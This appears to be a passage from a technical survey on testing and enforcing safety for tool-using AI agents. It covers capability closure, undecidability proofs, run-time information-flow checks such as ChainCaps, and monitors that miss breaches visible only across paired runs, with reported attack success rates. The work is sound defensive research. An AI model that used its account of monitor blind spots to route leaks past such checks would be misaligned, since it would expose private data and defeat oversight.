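Franco and Gershenson also prove a limit for testers who can only run an agent and watch its choices. They construct an agent that passes through every possible state of its memory before repeating one, and a twin that behaves identically except for a dangerous action in a single state. If the memory holds L entries and each can take B + 1 values, a tester may have to check

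(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

states to tell the two apart. With ten possible values and five entries, that is 100,004 states, and a real model's memory is vastly larger. Nobody is likely to build such an agent by accident. But the proof rules out any method that works for every agent by sampling its behaviour.

### Computing everything within reach

A tester can work out what the tools make possible without trying any sequences. The tester starts with what the agent has, adds everything this allows, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is called the closure. Because the calculation ignores the order of calls, a short one can cover sequences of every length.

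In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) sets out the method using a capability hypergraph, which consists of a finite set of capabilities and a set of rules. A capability is something the system can do, such as reading a list or making it public. Each rule has the form S → T, where S and T are sets of capabilities that share no members. Once everything in S is available, everything in T becomes available. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, which joins one item to one other, a rule can require several capabilities at once.

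The closure of a starting set A is the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. A program can compute it in rounds:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with the T of every rule whose S lies within Cᵢ

The program stops when a round adds nothing. Every round before that adds at least one capability, so the number of capabilities limits the number of rounds. The starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

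Suppose a company's policy is that outsiders must not learn what any named employee earns. The company has a list of pay by staff number and a directory that gives each employee's staff number. It is willing to publish either one, since neither links a name to a salary. Its agent has three tools (read_pay, read_directory and publish), and the tester writes three rules.

- read_pay and publish → the pay list is public
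- read_directory and publish → the directory is public
- the pay list is public and the directory is public → named salaries are public

| Round | Newly available |
|---|---|
| Start | read_pay, read_directory, publish |
| 1 | public pay list, public directory |
| 2 | public named salaries |
| 3 | nothing |

The closure contains the forbidden result, so the permissions allow a breach. The last rule needs no tool call, because anyone with both lists can match the numbers. The tester can trace the rules back to get a chain of four calls to try on the real tools: read the pay list, publish it, read the directory, publish it. If the company removes read_directory, the closure contains only the other two tools and the public pay list, so the permissions are safe. Removing read_pay instead also makes them safe.

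Spera's program tracks how many of each rule's conditions are still missing. It lowers the count when one of them becomes available and applies the rule when the count reaches zero, so it doesn't have to recheck every rule in every round. The work grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in any rule. With 150 capabilities and 200 rules of up to three conditions each, the program takes on the order of 750 small steps.

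### When two safe sets are unsafe together

Spera's main theorem is that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. The two lists prove this, because a set containing only the public pay list is safe, and so is a set containing only the public directory, but together they reveal the named salaries. So approving one agent that can publish pay lists and another that can publish directories doesn't establish that the company can safely run both.

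Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for agents that exchange messages. One of their agents only sends a number. The other stops immediately when it is alone, but runs a dangerous program if it receives that number. Testing each agent by itself would show nothing wrong with either.

An ordinary graph cannot represent the problem with the two lists, because each arrow means that one item is enough to obtain another. An arrow from the pay list to the named salaries would wrongly show that publishing the pay list alone is a breach. Without any arrows to the named salaries, the graph would miss the breach. Any item that two sets can reach together in such a graph can be reached from at least one of them alone, so combining two safe sets always produces a safe set.

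As Spera acknowledges, a tester can work around this by adding an artificial point to the graph for "both lists are public". The tester has to think of the combination in advance, but writing the joint rule requires that too. The difference between a graph and joint rules matters most for tools that build their graphs automatically by comparing one tool's output with another's input, because comparing two tools at a time cannot reveal a result that needs three. Several of the agent searches described earlier follow paths from one source to one sink. They could find the original salary leak, in which each step needs only the one before, but here they would find only two publications that are each harmless alone.

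Joint dependencies are common in ordinary work. To find the best price for a trip, for example, an agent may need the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels. Spera examined 900 multi-tool traces from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them (42.6%). The share was 47.4% on one benchmark and 36.5% on the other.

This is not a breach rate, because a joint dependency may not lead to anything forbidden. For the benchmark with the higher share, a program inferred the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of the traces. Spera planned to repeat the measurement on two more benchmarks but had no results yet.

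### Which parts are hard?

Spera proves that checking safety by closure is P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and using many processors probably doesn't speed it up much. This hardly matters for a few hundred tools.

Another of the complexity results looks wrong. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it allows a breach but removing any one member would prevent it. The three tools in the example form such a set. Spera states that deciding whether a set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large sets. But by the paper's own definitions, a tester can compute the closure of the whole set and then recompute it with each member removed, one at a time, which takes 11 quick calculations for ten capabilities.

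The main difficulty is the number of minimally unsafe sets. If a breach needs 20 steps and the agent has two different tools for each, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or more than a million. Each further step doubles the number, so listing them all soon becomes impractical, though checking the set of tools that an agent actually has remains easy.

Spera also claims that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, and uses this to justify a simple method for choosing which ones to add. The two lists are a counterexample. Adding the public directory to an empty set gives one new capability, but adding it to a set that already contains the public pay list gives two, the directory and the named salaries. Neither error affects the closure algorithm or the theorem about combining safe sets, both of which are short enough to check by hand.

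Spera concedes that the theorem is not new mathematics and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of capabilities for decades. Spera claims novelty for applying the theorem to AI agents. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and according to a footnote, a provisional patent covers the methods, so there is a commercial interest in presenting them as new.

### The same rules in a database language

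Datalog is a language for deriving new facts from a database by applying rules until nothing new follows. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to its simplest form, in which rules contain no variables. The rule about the two lists becomes

has(public_pay_list) ∧ has(public_directory) ⇒ has(public_named_salaries)

where ∧ means "and". The translation works in both directions and preserves both the closure and the minimally unsafe sets.

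A tester can therefore use existing Datalog software. Such software can record which starting facts led to each conclusion, so a report of a breach can name the tools involved. It can also update its conclusions after a change without starting again, which suits agents whose tool lists change. Spera proves large savings from this, but they apply to a longer report that also ranks every capability the agent might acquire. The plain closure is usually cheap enough to recompute. (This paper attributes the 42.6% to sessions from a telecoms deployment, which contradicts the original account.)

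The equivalence also makes the method's limits precise. In this form of Datalog, new facts can lead to further conclusions but never cancel old ones, and having a capability twice is the same as having it once. For the purchasing agent with a daily limit of $250, the closure contains "can buy a $90 item", and a second or third purchase adds nothing to it. A tester who wants to check the spending limit has to add a running total to the model.

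### Are the rules right?

If the tester leaves out the rule that joins the two lists, the program will report that the permissions are safe. A closure that contains no breach is a proof about the rules, so it holds for the real tools only if the rules include everything those tools can do.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes how a missing link can go unnoticed. Takashita wrote a checker that works out which dangerous operations each entry point of a program can reach. On a trading application, it caught all eight holes that Takashita had planted, while the existing test, a search for forbidden names, caught two. On a note-taking application, the checker reported three entry points that reached a dangerous operation, when there were actually 11. It had not followed one kind of message between parts of the program and had not recognised one way of writing module names.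 The trading application used neither, so the checker's success there had not revealed either fault.

Testers should include doubtful rules, just as API fuzzers should keep doubtful links, because running the chain on the real tools will expose any false alarm. Assuming that capabilities last forever is fairly safe for the same reason. If the company withdraws the pay list before publishing the directory, the closure will still combine them, which is sensible because someone may have kept a copy. Where access does end, the assumption causes false alarms. Conditions that require something to be absent also need care. If share_link works only on pages without a "confidential" label, the tester can leave out that condition and accept some extra alarms.

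Arguments are harder to handle. The closure of the original four-tool agent correctly contains a public page of salaries, because the permissions allow it. The company still wants the agent to publish menus, so it might add a check on what each page contains. To test whether the check is enough, the tester has to split "can publish a page" into separate capabilities for pages with and without salaries. Splitting 50 tools by 20 kinds of data gives 1,000 capabilities, which is still a small calculation. But amounts of money, file paths and free text can't be divided into a short list of kinds, so the tester has to decide in advance which differences matter.

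### One coding agent's tools

In the same September 2026 paper, Takashita computed what a commercial coding agent's tools could reach by asking the agent to list every tool available in a session and sort them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing files or sending a message to a person. The agent listed 143 tools, but it could see only 43 at the start and had to load the other 100 through a search tool. The 43 visible tools already covered all ten kinds of effect, although Takashita had expected the hidden tools to add some.

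One visible tool was a shell, which runs any command the agent writes. Takashita worked out whether each kind of effect would still be possible if every tool listed for it except the shell were removed. Five of the ten would be: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets from the session's environment. The others, including publishing and messaging, needed credentials that the shell didn't have. Removing only the shell would prevent just the reading of secrets, because other tools could produce every other effect.

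Six of the tools start other agents. If a new agent has the same tools as the agent that started it, the closure stays the same. If it has extra tools or credentials, the tester has to compute the closure of both agents' combined capabilities. Limits on each agent may also fail, because a new agent might start with a fresh spending allowance.

Takashita modelled how such agents could multiply. Suppose each agent tries to start b others, and the surrounding software approves each attempt with probability p. The population is certain to die out if bp is at most 1, so with eight attempts per agent the highest safe approval rate is one in eight. When Takashita raised the rate slightly, so that each agent started an average of 1.1 others, 21% of the simulated populations grew to 100,000. A limit on the total number of agents prevents this at any approval rate. The model assumes that approvals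 are independent, which would be wrong if earlier refusals affected the software's later decisions.

The inventory covers a single session, and the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions. The agent also couldn't see the permission checks on individual calls. The closure is therefore based on what the listed tools offer, including calls that those checks might refuse.

### When no algorithm can give the answer

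Computer scientists first studied this kind of question in operating systems. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects or objects. In one example, a process called Sam creates a file called Data, becomes its owner, and gives another process, Joe, the right to read it.

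Their safety question was whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before. They proved that this is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The table can simulate a general-purpose computer, with subjects as units of memory, rights as their contents and commands as program steps. New subjects provide as much memory as the program needs. If the right leaks exactly when the program finishes, an algorithm that could predict every leak could also predict whether any program will finish, which is known to be impossible.

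They found that the question is decidable if every command makes only one change to the table. But even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes, and they called systems limited to one "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the proof of how hard this restricted case is had wrongly assumed that a search for leaks could ignore deletions. They corrected the proof and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. They also showed that the general question stays undecidable under more intuitive definitions of a leak than the original, which counts a right as leaked if someone deletes it and then restores it to the same cell.

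A small table shows why the closure is so much easier to compute. With 10 subjects, 20 objects and three kinds of right, the table has 600 entries, each marking a right as present or absent. If commands can't create anything, the table has at most 2⁶⁰⁰ states, which a program could check in principle but not in practice. If commands can't delete anything either, each right needs to be added only once, so computing the closure takes at most 600 additions. Both restrictions apply to Spera's hypergraphs.

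It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, even though safety is undecidable in general. Harrison and colleagues compare this to ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous.

### Which case do agent tools resemble?

An agent that can write and run programs resembles the undecidable case. Franco and Gershenson prove this with an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish. A list of permitted tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because the dangerous program can be passed to it as ordinary input.

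Real agents have limited memory and running time. Franco and Gershenson show that the question becomes decidable if the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all limited, and if someone can recognise a dangerous program. But it is then PSPACE-complete, so any general method would probably take exponentially long on some agents. Their title is stronger than their proofs support, because the proofs cover only methods that must work for every agent. They don't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe.

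The four-tool salary agent is one of the easy cases. Its tools are fixed, none of them runs code or grants permissions, and the policy only needs to distinguish text with salaries from text without. A coding agent has a shell, can start other agents and may load new tools during a session, so it meets the assumptions of the undecidability proofs.

Its tester can still get a reliable answer by assuming that the shell can do everything its sandbox allows, and writing the rules accordingly, rather than predicting what each program will do. If the sandbox contains no salary data and has no way to obtain any, no program that runs there can leak a salary. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) relies on a similar restriction. Its checker considers only a finite set of effects registered in advance, so it always finishes, and it can return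 "indeterminate" when some behaviour remains unresolved.

Assuming the worst produces many alarms. If the sandbox can read the company's files and reach the internet, the closure will contain a leak of every file, including many leaks that no model would attempt. Running more tests can't remove these alarms, but the company can remove many of them by blocking the sandbox's access to the internet or to the private files.

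## Could checks at run time make the search unnecessary?

A company doesn't have to find every breaching chain in advance if it can stop each one as it forms. Every call passes through the software between the model and the tools, so that software can record what the agent has read and consult the record when the agent calls share_link. Such a check can stop chains of any length, including ones nobody has thought of. How well it works depends mostly on the labels people give tools and data, and a cautious check also interferes with ordinary work.

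### Permissions that shrink as data moves

ChainCaps, the system that Jiang and colleagues built against permission laundering, attaches a budget to every value. The budget is the set of sinks that the value may still reach. Someone sets a starting budget for each source of data. When a tool turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output gets the budget

B(y) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

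where Pass(tool) is a limit set for that tool and ∩ keeps only the sinks that all the sets share. Before any call that sends or writes data, ChainCaps works out which values contributed to the arguments. It allows the call only if the sink is in all of their budgets.

For the salary agent, the company might give the salary list the budget {internal page} and the canteen menu the budget {internal page, public link}. When the agent summarises the salaries, the summary keeps the budget {internal page}. The agent can save it to an internal page, but share_link requires "public link", so ChainCaps refuses that call. If the page holds the menu instead, ChainCaps allows the call.

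An intersection can only remove sinks, so no sequence of tools, however long, can give a value a sink that one of its sources lacked. This guarantee holds as long as the labels are right and all the data moves through ChainCaps.

The model complicates tracking because it can put any part of a text it has read into a later argument, and nobody can tell which words influenced what it wrote. ChainCaps therefore keeps an additional budget for everything the model has read. Each new text can shrink that budget, and whatever the model writes inherits it.

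Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, with three runs per task.

| Model | Attacks that worked without ChainCaps | Attacks that worked with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
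| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Most of the attacks that still worked used planted instructions, shell commands, or scripts that the agent wrote and later ran. ChainCaps can't track data inside a shell. Its budgets also list destinations, not amounts, so the purchasing agent could still make three $90 purchases in a day. A newer system, *AGATE* (2026), adds permissions that run out with use and a review of repeated effects.

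The quality of the labels matters more than anything else in the design. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let every ordinary task finish when experts wrote the labels. With labels written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks and still let every ordinary task finish. With naive labels, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and half the ordinary tasks failed. A company labeling its tools for the first time may well get results closer to those from naive labels than to those from expert labels.

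### A running sensitivity level

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) uses one sensitivity level for the whole session instead of a budget for each value. Each tool has a written policy that gives its level (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether it sends data outside, and whether its data must stay inside. Before a session starts, the software combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested, taking the strictest setting for each item.

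In the default setting, clearance mode, the software rejects a session if any tool has a lower level than the highest one present. The alternative, taint mode, drops that rule but still rejects sessions that combine a Confidential or Restricted tool with one that sends data outside. The researchers tried every combination of 16 policies, which governed 32 tools.

| Combinations | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
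|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| 560 sets of three | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These figures reflect how the researchers spread the 16 policies over the four levels, and 91 of the 95 blocked pairs had different levels. The experiment contained no attacks, so the figures don't measure the share of attacks stopped. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so under this catalogue an agent couldn't look up an opening time and email it to anyone.

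Checking whole sets of tools catches conflicts that checking pairs would miss. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three, so the software rejects the set.

During a session, the software looks up the level of each file or record the agent opens. The session's level is the highest one so far, so it never falls. If any of the data must stay inside, the software blocks the next call to an outbound tool and ends the session. In one demonstration, an agent queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the software blocks the upload.

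Under the stated rules, however, that session should never have started, because the database tool is Confidential, the upload tool sends data outside, and both modes refuse that combination. They would also refuse the harmless demonstration, in which an agent queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack. The running level therefore makes a difference only when a tool can open data more sensitive than its own label.

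The salary agent would have the same problem. If read_salaries were labelled Confidential and share_link outbound, a session with all four tools would not start in either mode. In clearance mode, the company would also need two copies of save_page, a Confidential one for payroll and a Public one for menus. The company could instead use a single general reading tool and label all the tools Public. The session could then start, and the software would block share_link only after the agent had opened the salary list.

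Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a company can notice and correct a wrongly blocked chain but can't take back a leak. That is a good reason to start strict but a weaker one to stay strict, since people who can't do their work tend to ask for looser labels or click "Always Allow".

### Rules about the order of calls

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, write the policy as logical rules over a list of facts about each call. They use answer set programming, a relative of Datalog that also allows exceptions. For the salary agent, the main rule would be roughly:

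block the task if call i reads salaries, call j makes a page public, i comes before j, and no exception covers the task.

The researchers tested 20 scenarios, eight of which had several steps, and the rules gave the right verdict on all 20. So did an ordinary program and a language model that received the same facts and the full policy. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary program, it still judged all 12 single calls correctly but let through four harmful workflows. The policy has to cover sequences explicitly, whatever software applies it. The perfect scores are weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the scenarios together with the rules.

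ToolGuardian also vets tools before anyone uses them. In a test on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions, it did best with evidence from descriptions and test runs, rejecting six of the malicious tools but restricting all eight harmless ones. When it could also analyse the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. It did not admit any harmless tool without conditions at any level of evidence.

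### When the checks block too much

Suppose the salary agent reads the salaries for one purpose, then reads the canteen menu, saves it and shares the page. Nothing leaks, but all three systems would refuse to let the agent share the page. The ToolGuardian rule depends only on the order of the calls, and the session level reflects everything the agent has opened. In ChainCaps, the menu has passed through a model that had already read the salaries, so it has lost the "public link" permission. The refusal is reasonable because the model could have copied a salary into the menu, but it also stops the agent from publishing a harmless menu.

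On a harder set of ordinary tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, much worse than in the main test. Resetting the model's budget between tasks cut this to 20%, but a reset could also let a leak through. In the earlier case of the pay review shared with a contractor, ChainCaps would stop the leak only if the page kept its own budget after the reset.

Security researchers call the underlying problem label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without any language model. They spread tasks of up to 20 calls across several agents, let sensitivity labels rise but never fall, and measured the share of calls that ended up with a high label. That share fell when they used more agents, linked them directly instead of through a coordinator, or gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. The salary company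 could likewise use one agent for payroll and another for menus. But each extra link must also be monitored, and no arrangement removed the problem. The researchers conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label.

ChainCaps has a basic form of this, a signed token that permits one particular call once. The salary company would need a token each time it published pay bands, because it calculates them from the salary list. If a person issues the tokens, the protection depends on that person's judgement, and the reviewers in the invoice experiment often approved unsafe requests.

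A score that counts only blocked attacks hides all of these costs. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, therefore pair a forbidden use with a required one in the same scenario, and give credit only if the system gets both right:

C = (1 − D) × A.

D is 1 if the forbidden use happens, and A is 1 if the required use happens. Each is 0 otherwise. A system that refuses everything scores zero.

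In the main experiment, each scenario contained two values of the same kind, one that the agent had to include in its output and one that it had to withhold. A reviewer that could identify a value's kind but not its permission withheld the forbidden value in about 88% of runs. However, it didn't handle both values correctly in any of the 1,152 runs, a failure that counting leaks alone would miss. When the researchers told the reviewer which value had which permission, it succeeded in about 97% of runs. Having ordinary code delete the forbidden value raised this above 99%. Similarly, a payroll company's filter that only recognises salary figures can't tell an employee's own payslip from a colleague's.

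Another of their experiments shows that a check can cover more messages without blocking more required actions. The researchers split a protected record among several agents and kept the proposed action fixed. Checking each message separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking all the messages together allowed none. Both methods allowed 459 of the 480 required actions.

These results come from favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues registered every protected value and its permission in advance, and the main experiment counted only exact copies as leaks, so a salary rounded to "about 61,000" would not have counted. The joint check also had to identify the record before it could protect it. When 15 agents each held a piece, the check failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, and the action went ahead.

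### A breach that takes two runs to see

The checks described so far assume that a complete record of one run contains the breach. Pandey and colleagues study a kind of policy for which this is false. Their example is an agent that arranges meetings and is allowed to reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why.

Suppose the user is busy at nine and free at ten and eleven. In one run, the nine o'clock entry is an ordinary meeting and the agent offers ten. In another run, the entry is a confidential interview, everything else is the same, and the agent offers eleven. Either offer is proper, but the choice depends on the interview, so a colleague who knows the agent's habits can learn something from the offer.

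The policy is a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the agent's stated purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive information it can read. D selects the part of hi(t) that is allowed to affect what the agent reveals, in this case which times are free. The agent's actual disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps only the features relevant to the policy, such as the times offered. If two runs have the same low(t) and the same D(hi(t)), they must also have the same α(obs(t)).

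This is a relaxed form of noninterference, an old security property that forbids secrets from affecting public outputs at all. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) notes that even a password checker violates the strict form, because its answer reveals whether a guess was right. The paper therefore limits how much information may leak, whereas Pandey and colleagues use D to specify which information may leak.

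The salary company could use such a policy for its pay bands, with D turning the salary list into the published bands. If one person's pay rises from 61,350 to 61,900 without changing any band, the public page must stay the same. Suppose the agent has added each team's average salary to the page. A search for planted figures would find nothing, because the page contains nobody's salary, but the raise would change the page.

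### Why one run is not enough

A monitor that sees only a single run can't detect such a breach, because the policy compares runs in pairs. If the only run available is t, it can be compared only with itself, and t always agrees with itself. Every run therefore complies when taken alone. A monitor that never raises an alarm on a compliant run can't raise one on any run, even with a better model or a longer record of the run.

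This result depends largely on its definition of a false alarm. One run can't violate a rule about pairs of runs, so an alarm raised on a single run counts as false even if the agent's written reasoning includes "avoid ten, because of the interview", which most people would call good evidence of a breach. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may therefore be useful in practice, though a model doesn't always write down the real reason for a choice.

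Chance makes the problem harder, because a language model may offer ten on one run and eleven on the next with the same calendar. Two different offers therefore don't prove a leak. A safe agent only has to keep the frequency of each offer the same. Pandey and colleagues show that any single offer could have come from some safe agent or some leaky one. Even many runs give only statistical evidence, because a leaky agent may differ from a safe one by an arbitrarily small amount.

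A company can instead accept false alarms and refuse every disclosure once the agent has read the private entries. A more selective version tracks decisions as well as data. *SPA* (2026), for instance, labels everything an agent does inside a loop with the sensitivity of the data it loops over. Pandey and colleagues expect such tracking to block nearly every disclosure after the agent has read something private, including disclosures that leak nothing.

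Prevention is often simpler. If the part of the agent that proposes times receives only the list of free slots, the interview can't affect which times it proposes. This requires an extra run, and the agent can no longer use the private entries helpfully, such as by leaving the user a gap before the interview.

### A ladder of monitors

Pandey and colleagues sort breaches into eight classes and rank monitors by how much they can observe. Each step up the ranking adds one kind of information and makes one more class detectable.

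| What the monitor can newly observe | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|
| Only the current call | nothing |
| What the user intended | calls outside the user's task |
| Labels for the purpose of data | use of data for the wrong purpose |
| Where data came from | outputs based on forbidden sources |
| Consent for each action | a disclosure without consent |
| Delegated authority | use of that authority without a fresh check |
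| Running totals | permitted disclosures that exceed a limit together |
| Labels that follow data between systems | labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
| Two runs side by side | disclosures that depend on protected facts |

The pattern of one class per step comes from how the researchers divided up the breaches, and they say a different division would change the intermediate steps. The last row doesn't depend on the division, because the proof covers every monitor limited to one run.

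The researchers placed six existing safeguards on this ladder. Having a person approve each tool covered none of the eight classes. Task Shield, which compares calls with the user's goal, covered one class, RTBAS covered three and CaMeL covered five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which track labels on data, covered seven. None of the six compared two runs. The researchers assessed published designs without running the software, so real versions might do worse on the other classes.

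The survey didn't cover ChainCaps, the session levels or the ToolGuardian rules, but each of these also works within a single run or session. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude leaks through the model's hidden state.

### Building the smallest witness

AL-SYNTH, the researchers' program for constructing breaches, uses a solver much as the earlier salary example did. It looks for a witness of length one, then two, and so on, so the first one it finds is as short as possible.

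For a policy about pairs of runs, AL-SYNTH puts two copies of the system into the same set of formulas. Both copies must have the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted view of the calendar, but their disclosures must differ. Any solution to the formulas is a pair of runs that breaks the policy. In the scheduling model, each run in the smallest such pair has three calls, which collect the calendar entries, combine them and report a free time.

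AL-SYNTH can also search for breaches that a particular monitor would miss. The tester adds a formula that requires all of the monitor's checks to pass. If the solver then finds no breach, the monitor would catch every breach up to the chosen length, at least in the model.

On small models, Pandey and colleagues compared AL-SYNTH with a program that tried every possibility, and both gave the same result for every combination of monitor and breach class. On one model with 11 possible actions, finding a shortest witness took less than a tenth of a second, even when they extended the search to 12 calls. Listing every witness was far slower, taking about two minutes to find all 29,337 at length seven. A tester who only needs to know whether a breach exists doesn't need the full list.

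### Do language models notice?

The researchers showed the scheduling witness to nine language models, one call at a time, and asked whether to allow each call. They tested each model on ten versions of the scenario, three times each. Eight of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never blocked a call in these trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked a call in three of its 30 trials, but also in one of 30 trials with a harmless version. All nine models always blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider, so they weren't simply lenient.

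When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them flagged the breach in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. However, Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged pairs in which both runs offered the same time, and a model may suspect a problem just because it is shown two runs side by side.

The Qwen3-30B agent that exceeded its disclosure limit in 22 of 60 runs committed a different type of breach, which a monitor can detect from a single run by counting disclosures. A guard that compared each call with the user's purpose made almost no difference, with 20 breaches in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures and refused any call that would exceed the limit reduced breaches to zero, and it blocked nothing in 120 runs of two harmless versions of the task.

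The researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether a strong model leaks through its choices. They ran the scheduling task 80 times, in matched pairs that differed only in the hidden reason, and found no leak. They put the upper limit on the leak rate at 3.7% of runs. That limit is hard to interpret, because this kind of leak would be a difference in how often the agent makes each offer, not an event in a single run. The model also passed ten runs with a planted instruction and ten with a narrow limit on consent, which leaves room for failure rates of up to 26%.

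The audit nearly produced the opposite result. An early analysis found a clear difference between the two conditions, and the difference persisted when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds. When they read the replies, they found that the agent had offered the same times in both conditions. They had chosen the wrong α for the definition, because their software was counting a word that happened to appear more often in one condition.

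### Paired runs in a fuzzer

An oracle that reads one trace misses the same leaks as a single-run monitor. Even if the fuzzer tries every sequence of calls, the oracle will pass both the run that offers ten and the run that offers eleven. To find the leak, a tester has to make a second version of the test that changes only the protected fact, run both versions many times, and compare how often the agent makes each offer.

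The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the agent offers ten o'clock in 50% of runs when the earlier entry is an ordinary meeting and in 30% when it is an interview. The usual formula for comparing two proportions shows that about 90 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate with an interview is 45% instead, the tester needs about 1,600 runs of each.

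A fuzzer that tests many pairs will also report false leaks by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 harmless pairs would produce about 50. Repeating those 50 tests with fresh runs should remove nearly all the false alarms.

Scripted calls can't reveal a leak that lies in the model's choices, because the script fixes those choices in advance. They work when a tool makes the choice, as when a calendar tool suggests times. If that tool always gives the same answer to the same request, a single pair of calls that produces two different suggestions proves the leak.

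The tester also has to guess which fact might matter. A test that swaps an ordinary meeting for an interview may miss an agent that reacts only to medical appointments. The swap must also change nothing else. If the interview is half an hour longer than the meeting, the list of free times changes, and the agent can properly offer a different time.

### Searching with the checks switched on

For the other breaches, the search becomes a way to test the run-time checks and their labels. A tester can leave the checks in place and have a script try to get a planted salary out. Any chain that still succeeds shows either a wrong label or a route that the checks don't cover. Suppose the company has given the salary list the right budget but forgotten that a backup tool returns the same figures with no restriction. ChainCaps would apply the faulty label, and nobody would notice the mistake until the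 search or an employee published the backup. Jiang and colleagues themselves call for tools that test the labels before deployment.

The same test setup can reveal over-blocking if the tester scores forbidden and ordinary tasks in pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did. If only forbidden tasks are scored, the easiest way to pass every security test is to tighten the labels until the agent can do nothing.

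*NOMOS* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a language model turns a written policy into guard code and rewrites the code until it passes a set of tests. The tests come from examples written by a language model, so a misreading of the policy could get into both the code and the tests. A search on the real tools, with an oracle that somebody has checked, would be more independent. *NOMOS* itself also looks for faults in the rules, such as a rule that refers to an argument the tool doesn't have. At run time, its rules rely only on tool results and what the user has said, never on the model's claims.

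Run-time checks also help the search. They record where each value came from, which an oracle would otherwise have to reconstruct. The calls they refuse in daily work show which chains the agent actually attempts. Each refusal is either a near miss or a false alarm. The tester can try variations of a near miss to find any that get through, while a false alarm means a label needs to be improved.

Where the labels are sound, the budgets cover chains of any length, so the tester can spend less time on long sequences of ordinary tools and more on shell commands, tools without labels, running totals and data that one session stores for another. When someone changes a label or adds a tool, a script can replay all the saved witnesses through the checks, without running the model, to see whether an old leak is possible again.
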